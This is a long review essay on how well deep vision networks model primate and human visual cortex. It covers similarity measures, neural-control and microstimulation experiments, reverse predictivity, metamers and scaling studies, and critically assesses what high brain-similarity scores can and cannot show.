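Two networks can give the same output for every image without representing the images alike. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. Such a network computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$, and its internal representation is $h = W_1 x$. For any matrix $Q$ that has an inverse,

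$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)x.$$

The network on the right represents images as $Qh$ instead of $h$. Its second layer undoes the change, so the output is the same.

Suppose the network has a face unit and a wheel unit. A portrait produces activity (1, 0), a parked car (0, 1) and a cyclist (1, 1). The cyclist is at a distance of 1 from both the portrait and the car. Now let $Q$ multiply the face unit's activity by 10 and the wheel unit's by 0.1. The cyclist becomes (10, 0.1), which is 0.1 from the portrait and 10 from the car. RSA between the two versions of the network is 0.50, although their outputs are identical. The example also works with ReLU, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

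Two networks can also have identical internal representations but different outputs. If they share $W_1$ but have different $W_2$, RSA is 1, yet one might detect faces and the other wheels. A perfect match in one layer therefore doesn't show how later layers use the information.

How much a network's internal representation can vary depends on the constraints on the network. If it only has to produce the right outputs, almost any representation will work. Braun and colleagues constructed a correct solution in which the points for different items formed the outline of an elephant. But if the sum of the network's squared weights must also be as small as possible, the representation can only be rotated or reflected, and the training data fix the distances between images. In the face and wheel example, if $W_1$ and $W_2$ both start as the identity matrix, the squared weights add up to 4 in the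 original version and about 200 in the stretched one.

Braun and colleagues also found that a network can tolerate noisy inputs, or generalise well to new examples, and still have an arbitrary representation. But if it tolerates noise in its weights, its representation must reflect the task. Their simulations suggest that the same holds in nonlinear networks. High RSA between a network and a brain may thus be a sign of shared pressures, such as a need to keep working when connections are unreliable, as well as a shared task.

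### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows the brain's exact architecture, so we can't check whether the best-scoring model has the right one. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial networks in place of the brain. They used six: three convolutional networks, a vision transformer, MLP-Mixer, and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activity back into earlier steps. Each network served in turn as the "brain", and all six were candidate models. The correct candidate usually had the same architecture and training images as the "brain" but different starting weights, though MLP-Mixer was compared with an exact copy of itself.

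The test was easier than a real neuroscience experiment because there was no noise, the correct architecture was always among the candidates, and each layer supplied 3,000 units, compared with the few hundred recording sites typical of experiments on single neurons. Regression still gave the wrong architecture the highest score for several layers of two convolutional networks and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet-18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent model CORnet-S scored highest. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet-18 was recurrent. Han and colleagues note that neuroscientists have used similar scores to help argue for recurrence in the ventral stream.

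CKA identified the correct architecture every time, although some wrong candidates came close. Its margin improved when Han and colleagues used all the units of the target layer. The choice of images mattered for both measures. To compare image sets, the researchers used the index

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the correct candidate's score and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. Photographs and realistic synthetic objects gave higher values than the textures and noise that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since there were only 135 textures and noise images and at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets.

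Identifying a general type of architecture was harder. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, this time leaving the exact target architecture out of the candidates. This is closer to a comparison with the brain, because no candidate has exactly the brain's architecture. The two types' scores overlapped widely, with no significant difference for 15 of the target layers under CKA and 10 under regression.

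AlexNet's regression scores for macaque visual cortex were as high as, or slightly higher than, its scores for a second AlexNet with different starting weights. The second AlexNet has the same architecture and should be the closer match, so regression scores in this range are poor evidence about architecture.

### Confounds in the images

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object to the way researchers choose images for these comparisons. In a controlled experiment, a researcher changes one property of an image and measures the effect. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score instead average over images that differ in shape, texture, colour, size and background at once. They argue that a good average can't show which of these properties produced it. A model with a good score may also work differently from the brain, they argue, just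 as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in a completely different way.

A model that represents texture could predict brain responses to shape, because the two go together in ordinary photographs, where cats have both the shape and the texture of cats. But when a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people usually answer "cat", while many networks rely on the texture.

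Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that revealed its category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the patches. The researchers then varied the positions and compared the networks with existing recordings from macaque IT, made with photographs that had no patches. When categories that evoked similar responses in IT also had patches close together, RSA scores rose as high as those of networks pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. With three categories, for example, patches at the corners of a triangle can reproduce the three distances between IT responses exactly.

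This experiment proves that a network can get a good RSA score for the wrong reason. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers used the IT data to decide where to put the patches. The texture example is more worrying in practice, since texture and shape naturally go together in photographs. In then-unpublished work, the same group found that regression scores also rose sharply when the test images contained the patches, regardless of their arrangement.

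Bowers and colleagues also question how well the scores generalise. At the time, Brain-Score's results for IT came from five studies with three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. Scores on its two V1 benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.42 across models. One network ranked in the top 10 on one benchmark, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with a score of 0.245.

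Some of the commentators who published replies to the critique largely agreed with it. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the mismatch in strategy is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, but that better training data and learning algorithms can fix it. Slagter (2023) calls for modelling perception as an active process guided from the top down instead of a mostly bottom-up response to images.

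Malhotra and Bowers later argued that models predict IT largely by processing the backgrounds of images. In response, Feather and colleagues point out that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a model that predicts responses to the background may be capturing something IT does. This is a good answer where the brain uses the property in question, and recordings can show whether it does. It doesn't help with the pixel patches, which the monkeys never saw.

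### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues propose a standard for success, which they call the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if it is as close to brains as brains are to one another, and a complete model of an organism must pass for behaviour as well as for brain activity. The test for brain activity works as follows:

1. Choose a measure and use it to compute the distance between every pair of brains.
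2. Compute the distance between the model and each brain.
3. Test whether the two sets of distances differ significantly.
4. Pass the model if they don't, and if its distances are not systematically larger by a statistic such as the average.

Measuring how well one brain predicts another would help explain why a model falls short of the noise ceiling. If the model reaches 0.70 of the ceiling and one brain predicts another at only 0.75, most of the shortfall reflects differences between individuals, which no single model could match for everyone.

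But the test has the weaknesses of whatever measure the researchers choose, and the same model can pass or fail depending on that choice. Feather and colleagues don't prescribe a measure, although they recommend the strictest one that suits the question. In the video data, Höfling and colleagues found that the best models reached or exceeded the brain-to-brain level in almost every region under regression. Under RSA they were well below it in most regions, and the best score for V1 was 57% of the brain-to-brain figure.

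Noise can also make the standard too easy to meet. Suppose two people's brains carry exactly the same signal, but half the variance in each recording is noise. Their recordings will correlate at 0.50. A model has no noise of its own, so one that correlates with the signal at only 0.80 will correlate with either recording at $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.57. The model scores higher than the other person's brain even though it matches the signal less well. Feather and colleagues call for a correction that removes this advantage. Höfling and colleagues suggest predicting each person's responses from the average of everyone else's, which contains less noise and sets a much higher standard.

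With small samples, a model can also pass because the data are too weak to detect a difference. With a symmetric measure such as RSA, three animals give three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. Even if all three model distances are larger than the distances between brains, a rank test can't produce a two-sided $p$ value below 0.10. Every model would pass step 3, and the result would depend only on the average in step 4.

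Meeting the standard also doesn't rule out a confound in the images. If texture and shape always occur together in a test set, a model that uses texture could match people's brains as closely as they match one another, even if people use shape. Feather and colleagues reply that researchers can add the results of controlled experiments as another measure. That makes the proposal compatible with Bowers and colleagues' demands, but researchers still have to design those experiments.

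### What a high score supports

A high score on new images justifies using the model to predict how the same brain region will respond to similar images. Höfling and colleagues distinguish between a tool for predicting the brain and a model of how it computes, and they think the usual scores may be enough for a predictive tool. Such a tool can be useful however it works internally. For instance, a researcher could run thousands of photographs through it to choose a few hundred for an expensive experiment.

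A high regression score also shows that weighted sums of the layer's activations can recover much of the information in the region's measured responses. A high RSA or CKA score shows that the layer and the region represent many of the same images as similar to one another. Nakamura and colleagues stress that these conclusions depend on the region, the images, the data processing and the type of fit.

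A comparison between two models supports stronger conclusions when they differ in only one way. If two networks have the same architecture and task but different training images, a clear and repeatable gap in their scores is evidence that the images matter. Conwell and colleagues reached their main positive result this way. A clear failure can also be informative. Regression is very flexible, so if a layer still predicts a brain region poorly despite reliable recordings and plenty of images, researchers have good reason to reject it as a model of that region.

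## Do models with equal scores pass stronger tests?

Ordinary photographs are a lenient test of an encoding model because shape and texture usually occur together in them. Stricter tests use images or brain interventions for which equally accurate models make different predictions. Networks trained to resist small changes to their input do better than ordinary networks on several of these tests.

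### Controlling a neuron with an image

In a neural control experiment, researchers use an encoding model to make images that should set a neuron's firing at chosen levels, and then record how the neuron actually responds. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared two versions of ResNet-50 this way. One was ordinary. The other had undergone adversarial training, in which developers keep altering the training images slightly to mislead the network and train it to answer correctly anyway. The procedure, which they carried out in the face patches of two macaques, was as follows:

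1. They recorded responses to photographs and used 800 of them to fit an encoding model for each recording site from each network.
2. They tested the encoding models on other photographs. The two networks did almost equally well at many sites, and the researchers kept the five most reliable sites.
3. They altered ten photographs in 11 graded steps each, to raise, maintain or lower a site's predicted response. Their method, feature accentuation, uses the model's gradient, which gives the small pixel changes that affect the prediction most.
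4. They showed the altered pictures to the same monkey the next day.

In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and recorded responses averaged 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In the second, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network tended to alter the contours of faces, while the ordinary one altered textures such as hair and fur.

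These correlations show that firing rose roughly in step with the intended level, but not that it reached that level. A neuron whose firing always changed by a fifth of the intended amount would still have a correlation of 1.

*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports that the team later extended the experiment to five macaques, three visual areas (V3, V4 and the front of IT) and ten networks. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Only an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer consistently controlled the neurons, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Since one is convolutional and the other is a transformer, the training seems to have mattered more than the architecture. The targets were also demanding, because the 11 firing rates extended far beyond the neurons' usual range, according to the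 team's description of the work in *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026).

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also found an advantage for adversarially trained networks. It computed small image changes that strongly affect an encoding model's prediction. Changes computed from ordinary networks had little effect on models with other architectures, whereas those from adversarially trained networks also affected other models and altered the image in ways people could understand.

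*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* reports that monkey neurons are about as susceptible to small image changes as adversarially trained networks are. Adversarial training may therefore help by bringing a network's sensitivity closer to that of neurons, which is well above zero.

### Why good predictors can fail at control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the difference with a simplified linear model. An encoding model predicts a response as $w^T x$, where $x$ holds the image's features and $w$ their weights. If the weights are wrong by $\delta$ and the features vary independently, the average squared error this adds to the predictions is

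$$\sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how much feature $i$ varies among natural images. A wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies, such as very fine texture, therefore costs almost nothing. But control changes the image along $w$ itself, so the same wrong weight has its full effect.

Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, so its true weights for shape and texture are (1, 0). Shape has a variance of 1 in photographs and texture has a variance of 0.01. A model with weights (1, 2) is wrong about texture, yet its predictions for photographs correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.98. To raise the predicted response by 1, an experimenter moves the image along (1, 2), which changes shape by 0.2 and texture by 0.4. The neuron's response rises by only 0.2. The texture has changed by four standard deviations, so the image no longer resembles a natural photograph.

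Such errors are likely because it is hard to estimate the weight of a feature that barely varies. In ordinary least squares, the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, so it would be 100 times larger for texture than for shape in this example. Ridge regression shrinks the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right.

Wang and colleagues also found that some models that fail to control neurons can still predict which images from other models will succeed. In the example, if a better model changes only the shape, by 1, the faulty model correctly predicts that the response will rise by 1. A model that fails at control may therefore have the feature the neuron responds to but also be sensitive to irrelevant ones.

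This account doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training helps. A plausible reason is that it makes a network less sensitive to fine texture, so feature accentuation can't raise the predicted response by changing texture alone.

Generating realistic images is another way to avoid the problem. The Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* describes an fMRI experiment in which researchers used an encoding model to guide an image generator towards pictures that would activate particular brain regions. In 12 new participants, the targeted regions responded strongly to these pictures and were more selective for their categories than with natural photographs. The method is useful for experiments, but it tests the encoding model less strictly than feature accentuation does, because the generator can keep the pictures realistic even when some of the model's weights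 are wrong. Feature accentuation uses no generator, so such errors show up in the result.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Predicting a model's units from brain activity, as Thobani and colleagues did with the TDANN, reveals features that an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the units, can leave out. Suppose a network has one unit each for shape, colour and fine texture, and a brain has neurons only for shape and colour. The encoding model can predict the brain perfectly by giving the texture unit a weight of zero. In the reverse direction, brain activity predicts the shape and colour units perfectly and the texture unit not at all, so the average score is 67%.

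*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; final version March 2026) tested how well neurons in macaque IT can be predicted from models, and models from the neurons. The test used 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten kinds of object and another 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Models that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that couldn't be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

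Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, concludes that networks represent more dimensions than the brain does. Many of the extra dimensions may be brittle features that help with the training images but don't generalise. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from the brain, which supports this interpretation. According to Mineault, it also fits with Chen and Bonner's finding that a few shared dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain, because the extra dimensions each carry little variance and so hardly affect the usual scores. The extra dimensions may be the same kind that cause errors in neural control.

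As with coarse fMRI data, some features may only seem to be missing, because electrodes sample only a small fraction of the neurons in IT. The symmetry between monkeys doesn't rule this out, because two equally sparse samples could predict each other equally well even if both missed the same features. If adding neurons soon stops improving predictions of a model unit, that is better evidence that IT lacks the unit's feature, at least in a form that a weighted sum of neural responses can recover.

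The features that neurons predict well seem to matter more for recognition. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the best-predicted units matched people's and macaques' success at telling objects apart more closely than the worst-predicted units did. Monkey neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted well were also better predictors of human behaviour. A network could therefore share useful features with the brain and also have many others that contribute little to human-like recognition.

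*Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that larger capacity and training for a single task made networks better at predicting neurons but made the networks' units harder to predict from neurons. Training with several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved prediction in both directions.

Researchers can also train for a better reverse score indirectly. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 without labels and added a loss that controls how quickly variance falls from one dimension to the next. They assumed that the variance of dimension $i$ is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. In the networks with the largest $\alpha$, the share of variance in the model's units that macaque neurons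 explained rose from 12% to 29%.

The variance explained in neurons appears to have fallen from well over 40% to about a third. This estimate comes from the reverse scores and the harmonic mean of the two directions, which rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest, but it seems larger than that. The reverse score also kept improving after $\alpha$ had passed 1, the value that earlier work reported for visual cortex. A network can evidently become easier to predict from the brain while becoming less like the brain in another respect. Kostousov and colleagues tested only one layer of one architecture on one set of recordings, so other networks may behave differently.

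*The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that IT cortex encodes an object's position in coordinates that match perception, while current networks do not.

### Metamers and disagreements

Reverse prediction can reveal differences between images that a network registers but the brain ignores. Model metamers reveal differences that people notice but a network ignores. To make one, a researcher records a layer's activity $h(x)$ for a photograph $x$. The researcher then adjusts the pixels of another picture $x'$, often starting from noise, to minimise

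$$\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert^2.$$

When the difference between a layer's responses to two pictures reaches zero, all the later layers receive the same input from both, so the network gives the same answer. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the same object in both pictures. But suppose a layer records how many edges there are at each angle and not where they are. A photograph of a face and a jumble of the same edges would produce the same response in that layer, although a person would recognise a face only in the photograph.

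*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used this method and found that people often could not recognise a network's metamers. A network can score highly on photographs despite this problem, because photographs rarely include pairs that differ only in what the network ignores.

Researchers can also make images, often called controversial stimuli, that cause models to disagree. Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed this approach in 2026. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models recognise normal digits almost perfectly, so researchers can learn little from them about which model is most like people. Researchers instead create an ambiguous image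 that one model labels as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see.

Controversial images compare models more efficiently than ordinary ones. If two models give the same answer for 98% of ordinary digits, only about 20 in 1,000 digits help to compare them, whereas every controversial image does. However, the comparison shows only which of the two models agrees with people more often. That model may still be wrong about many of the images, and a third model might do better than both.

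Prince and colleagues applied the same method to neurons, making images for which one of their two networks predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. In both monkeys, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. This strengthens the case from neural control, because both networks had to predict responses to the same images.

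### Stimulating a patch of cortex

In microstimulation, an electrode passes a small current into cortex and activates the neurons around it. Predicting the effect requires a model that represents which neurons are nearby, as topographic models such as the TDANN do. In 2024, Schrimpf and colleagues tested topographic models against experiments others had already done. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) says this work showed that the models could anticipate how microstimulation and other interventions affect behaviour.

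Mehrer and colleagues then used TDANNs to plan new experiments in two macaques with electrode grids in IT:

1. They trained 43 TDANNs on different collections of images and chose those that best predicted each monkey's recordings.
2. They moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes across the model's sheet until its responses best matched those of the real grid. This paired each real electrode with a place in the model.
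3. For each candidate electrode, they generated sequences of seven pictures that ran from one extreme of the site's preferences to the other.
4. They simulated stimulation in the model and chose the sites and sequences with the largest predicted effects.
5. They showed the monkey one of the seven pictures, followed by the two extremes, and the monkey looked at the extreme that seemed more similar. They stimulated the site on a random half of the trials.

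In the model, stimulation changed the activity of a unit at distance $d$ from the electrode by

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f, \; r_{\text{max}}) \, e^{-d/\lambda(I)}.$$

$r_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline firing rate, $f$ is the number of pulses per second, $\gamma$ converts pulses into firing, and $r_{\text{max}}$ is a limit of 200 spikes per second. The distance $\lambda(I)$ grows with the current $I$. A change of 200 spikes per second at the electrode falls to 74 at a distance of $\lambda$ and 27 at twice that distance. The layout matters in this formula because rearranging the units on the sheet would change which ones the current reaches.

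The researchers measured the effect as a change in the area under the curve that relates the seven pictures to the monkey's choices. They ran two experiments that differed slightly in how far apart the candidate electrodes had to be.

| | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Overall shift in the monkey's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first monkey | 0.58 ($p$ = 0.024) | not significant |
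| Experiment 1, second monkey | 0.53 ($p$ = 0.019) | not significant |
| Experiment 2, first monkey | 0.09 ($p$ = 0.8) | significant ($p$ = 0.043) |

The correlation in the last row comes from the earlier version of the paper by Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025). Each experiment produced only one of the two results the researchers wanted. In the first, the model predicted which sites would have larger effects, but stimulation didn't reliably shift choices in the intended direction. In the second, stimulation did shift choices as intended, but the model didn't predict which sites would work best. The correlations in the first experiment are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.20 to 0.89 and 0.16 to 0.85, and the model tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

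Mehrer and colleagues mainly blame the weaker correlation on the deteriorating signal from the implants. The number of sites they could test in the first monkey fell from 13 to 9, and they could not run the second experiment in the other monkey. They may be right, but they have since removed the implants and can't check. They also had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and pictures, so the significant shift doesn't show that the model's choices were better than random ones.

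It is also unclear how much the topographic training contributed. In the first monkey, the same architecture trained without the spatial loss predicted IT responses about equally well, explaining 27% of the variance in one session and 19% in another. Mehrer and colleagues did not use that network to plan stimulation, though a researcher could give its units positions after training, for instance by placing each near the electrode whose responses it matches best. They list the relevance of topography as a question for future work.

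The pictures also gave information about the likely effect of stimulation. Mehrer and colleagues made each picture sequence from the monkey's recordings, by increasing or decreasing the activity at one site while holding the other sites fixed. Knowing what a site responds to already suggests which way stimulation should push the monkey's choices. A fair test of the layout would compare the TDANN with an ordinary network that had a fitted map, using the same recordings and pictures.

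Mehrer and colleagues also translated the model's activity into pictures to show what a monkey might see during stimulation. Simulated current in a face-selective region turned a cat's tail into a second face and enlarged a bear's face. An epilepsy patient reported seeing similar illusory faces when researchers stimulated a face-selective region. But the pictures show only how the model's activity changed, because nobody recorded the monkeys' neural activity during stimulation and the monkeys could not describe what they saw.

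This is still the best case for layout as a scientific tool, but it concerns interpretability only in the sense of finding parts that cause an output. The researchers could choose a site without saying what it represented. The seven-picture sequences help a person see what a site responds to, but they come from the recordings and the image generator, so researchers could make them without a topographic model.

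Models useful for planning interventions may even be hard to interpret. Feather and colleagues note that models built from mathematically interpretable features, such as the simple striped patterns called Gabor filters that researchers used to model V1, have consistently failed to predict large-scale neural activity well.

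## Do models that match the brain better also behave more like people?

As recognition networks improved from poor to moderate accuracy, they predicted brain activity better and also made errors more like people's. This link has weakened among the most accurate networks, where brain similarity scores have levelled off or fallen, while agreement with people's behaviour still rises on some measures and falls on others.

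A correlation across existing models can't show that likeness to the brain causes human-like behaviour, because strong models differ from weak ones in many ways. Researchers have tested the causal claim more directly by building brain-like structure into networks or training them on brain recordings. Some of the resulting networks behave more like people in specific ways, but it is often unclear whether their likeness to the brain is the reason.

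### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. As Mineault explains it, networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations, because only one geometry fits a dense enough sample of reality. Networks trained on small or unrepresentative data each have their own blind spots. Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations are another case of this convergence.

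If this were exactly true of the brain, more capable networks should match it better and, presumably, behave more like people. Neuroscientists would then get better models of vision as AI improved. The choice of architecture should also matter less with more training.

Good evidence for the point about architecture comes from *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), which compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. After training on few images, the architectures differed widely in how well they predicted the recordings. The recurrent network CORnet-S did well, while vision transformers did badly. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. But networks with equal scores can represent images differently, so the narrower gap is only weak evidence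 that the networks had converged on one representation.

### Behaviour improves while brain scores level off

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) measured how closely the same networks matched primate brains and behaviour. They trained over 600 networks from scratch, varying the architecture, size and number of training images. For the brain scores, they used regression to predict recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. For the behaviour score, they fitted a simple classifier to each network's features using 2,160 labelled images, then compared its pattern of confusions on 240 other images with that of primates.

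They summarised the results with two curves:

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used for training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. The curves give these scores:

| Training computation | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ operations | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{20}$ operations | 0.47 | 0.44 |
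| Unlimited | 1 | 0.48 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Even if the behaviour curve holds, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score would take about 100,000 times as much computation.

The scores can diverge because they depend on different parts of a network's activity. Suppose IT carried 100 independent signals of equal strength, and only 10 of them helped to tell the test objects apart. A network with only those 10 signals could confuse the same objects as a monkey does, but it would explain only 10% of the variance in IT. Training a network to recognise objects pushes it to learn the 10 useful signals but not the other 90.

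The rest of the results fit this account. Extra computation improved the match to human behaviour most, then the match to visual areas IT, V4, V2 and V1, in that order, so the gains were larger closer to the final decision. The behaviour score rose closely with accuracy in recognising objects. The pattern was the same when networks learned without labels. More images helped more than larger networks did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, for the best average score, a tenfold increase in computation should go into about five times as much data and a network twice the size.

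The primate behaviour data come from an older experiment in which 1,472 people and five macaques completed over a million trials. In *Large scale, high resolution comparison of the core visual object recognition* (Rajalingham, 2018), the networks of the time predicted which objects primates confuse, but not which individual images primates find hard. Gokce and Schrimpf's curve suggests that larger networks and more data are gradually improving the agreement with primate behaviour, without a similar improvement in the brain scores.

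The level at which brain scores flatten depends on the recordings and on how much data researchers have for fitting the regression, so 0.48 is not a general limit. In the 2026 study, a linear fit scored 0.80 on one large set of monkey recordings and 0.25 on one set of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which pick up electrical activity at the scalp. But scores flattened on all eight data sets as networks grew, so the levelling off is well supported.

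### Is there a decline past 70% accuracy?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, go further and argue that the best networks are getting worse as models of primate vision. They made three comparisons:

- On Brain-Score's recordings from macaque IT, the match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best explained about half the variance. It then declined.
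- They also used recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of photographs, which show how strongly IT neurons respond to each part. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises ImageNet pictures more accurately than people do, matched these recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.
- In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that they thought were important for recognising it. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet, which captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched less well.

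The third comparison doesn't necessarily contradict Gokce and Schrimpf, who found that behaviour kept becoming more human-like. They compared the answers that networks and people gave, while the third comparison looked at the parts of the picture behind those answers. A person might recognise a boat by its hull while a network relies on the water around it. Both would say "boat", and both might struggle with similar pictures, so the network could score well on confusions and badly on ClickMe. Linsley and colleagues report that accurate networks do rely on things like backgrounds and watermarks.

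The maps for people and networks also measure slightly different things. A person's map shows what they believed was important, while a network's map shows where small changes in the pixels would alter its answer. If networks started responding differently to these small changes, their maps could match people's maps less well even if the networks still used the same parts of the object.

The evidence that brain scores decline is weaker than the evidence that they plateau. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through only the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. The best of 100 networks will usually score higher than the best of 10 with the same average, so such a line can fall just because there are fewer networks at one end. This is less of a concern in the second comparison, where 111 networks were about as accurate as people.

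Gokce and Schrimpf could not have found a decline with their formula, because it describes a curve that only rises towards a limit. In a better check, the 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues fitted similar curves to one group of networks and then tested them on much larger ones, some trained on over two billion images. The larger networks roughly followed the curves instead of falling below them. Among networks above 40% accuracy, more accurate ones still tended to match the brain better, with correlations of 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on Ecoset, a collection of images of everyday objects. But many of these networks were below 70% accuracy, so the correlations don't rule out a decline among the most accurate ones.

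Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that might explain the change. Below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data matched IT better. Above it, neither factor explained the differences in how well networks matched IT, and neither did architecture, number of layers or number of parameters.

### Model size, training length and image type

Studies of ready-made networks can't easily separate the effects of size and data, because developers usually change both together. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) varied them separately in DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. The researchers trained eight versions from scratch and used them to predict fMRI responses and recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks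 the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment.

All three factors affected the match:

- **Training length.** The average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and reached half its final value after only about 2% of the training. The match to early visual areas developed first, and the match to prefrontal cortex took much longer.
- **Model size.** The correlation was 0.096 for the smallest version, with 21 million parameters, and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.
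- **Image type.** Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, of everyday scenes, land seen from satellites, or cells under a microscope. Every kind of image improved the match, but everyday scenes improved it most, even in V1.

These correlations are low partly because they are averages over many voxels, the best of which reached 0.45. Still, a network about 50 times larger scored only 0.011 higher, which is consistent with a plateau. Raugel and colleagues report $p$ values below 0.001 for the differences between sizes, but a rank test on the eight people in the fMRI data can't give a two-sided $p$ value below 0.008. They must have treated something other than people as independent observations, so it is uncertain how well the small differences would replicate in new participants.

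The result for image type is more useful because image type was the only difference between the three networks. Gokce and Schrimpf similarly found that training on handwritten digits barely improved the match to the brain and behaviour, and that photographs of places helped less than general collections of object images. The image-type result also supports part of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks trained on unrepresentative images were less brain-like.

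The order in which DINOv3 matched brain regions resembles human development. The regions it matched late in training tend to expand most between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. But many properties of cortex change together from the back of the brain to the front, so we can't tell from this correlation which of them matters.

Raugel and colleagues say their results show how machines come to "see like us", but they did not test behaviour. Even if DINOv3 matches the brain better after more training, it could still make different mistakes from people.

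### Comparing decisions image by image

Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures something between brain similarity and behaviour. It compares the information in two systems that would be useful for a particular decision, and ignores the rest of their activity. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used it to compare networks with recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques. The monkeys had seen 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. The calculation works as follows:

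1. Choose two kinds of object, such as animals and boats.
2. Reduce each system's activity to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the two kinds.
3. Give every picture a score for how far along that direction it lies. A clear animal has a score at one end, and a picture that is hard to classify lies near the middle.
4. Correlate the two systems' scores for the animal pictures alone, and then for the boat pictures alone.
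5. Correct for noise, and average over all pairs of categories.

Because step 4 uses one kind of object at a time, two systems get a high DVC only if the same animals are clear cases for both and the same ones are doubtful. Both could tell animals from boats and still have a low DVC.

| Comparison | DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
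| Monkeys with adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with networks trained on larger data sets | 0.24 |

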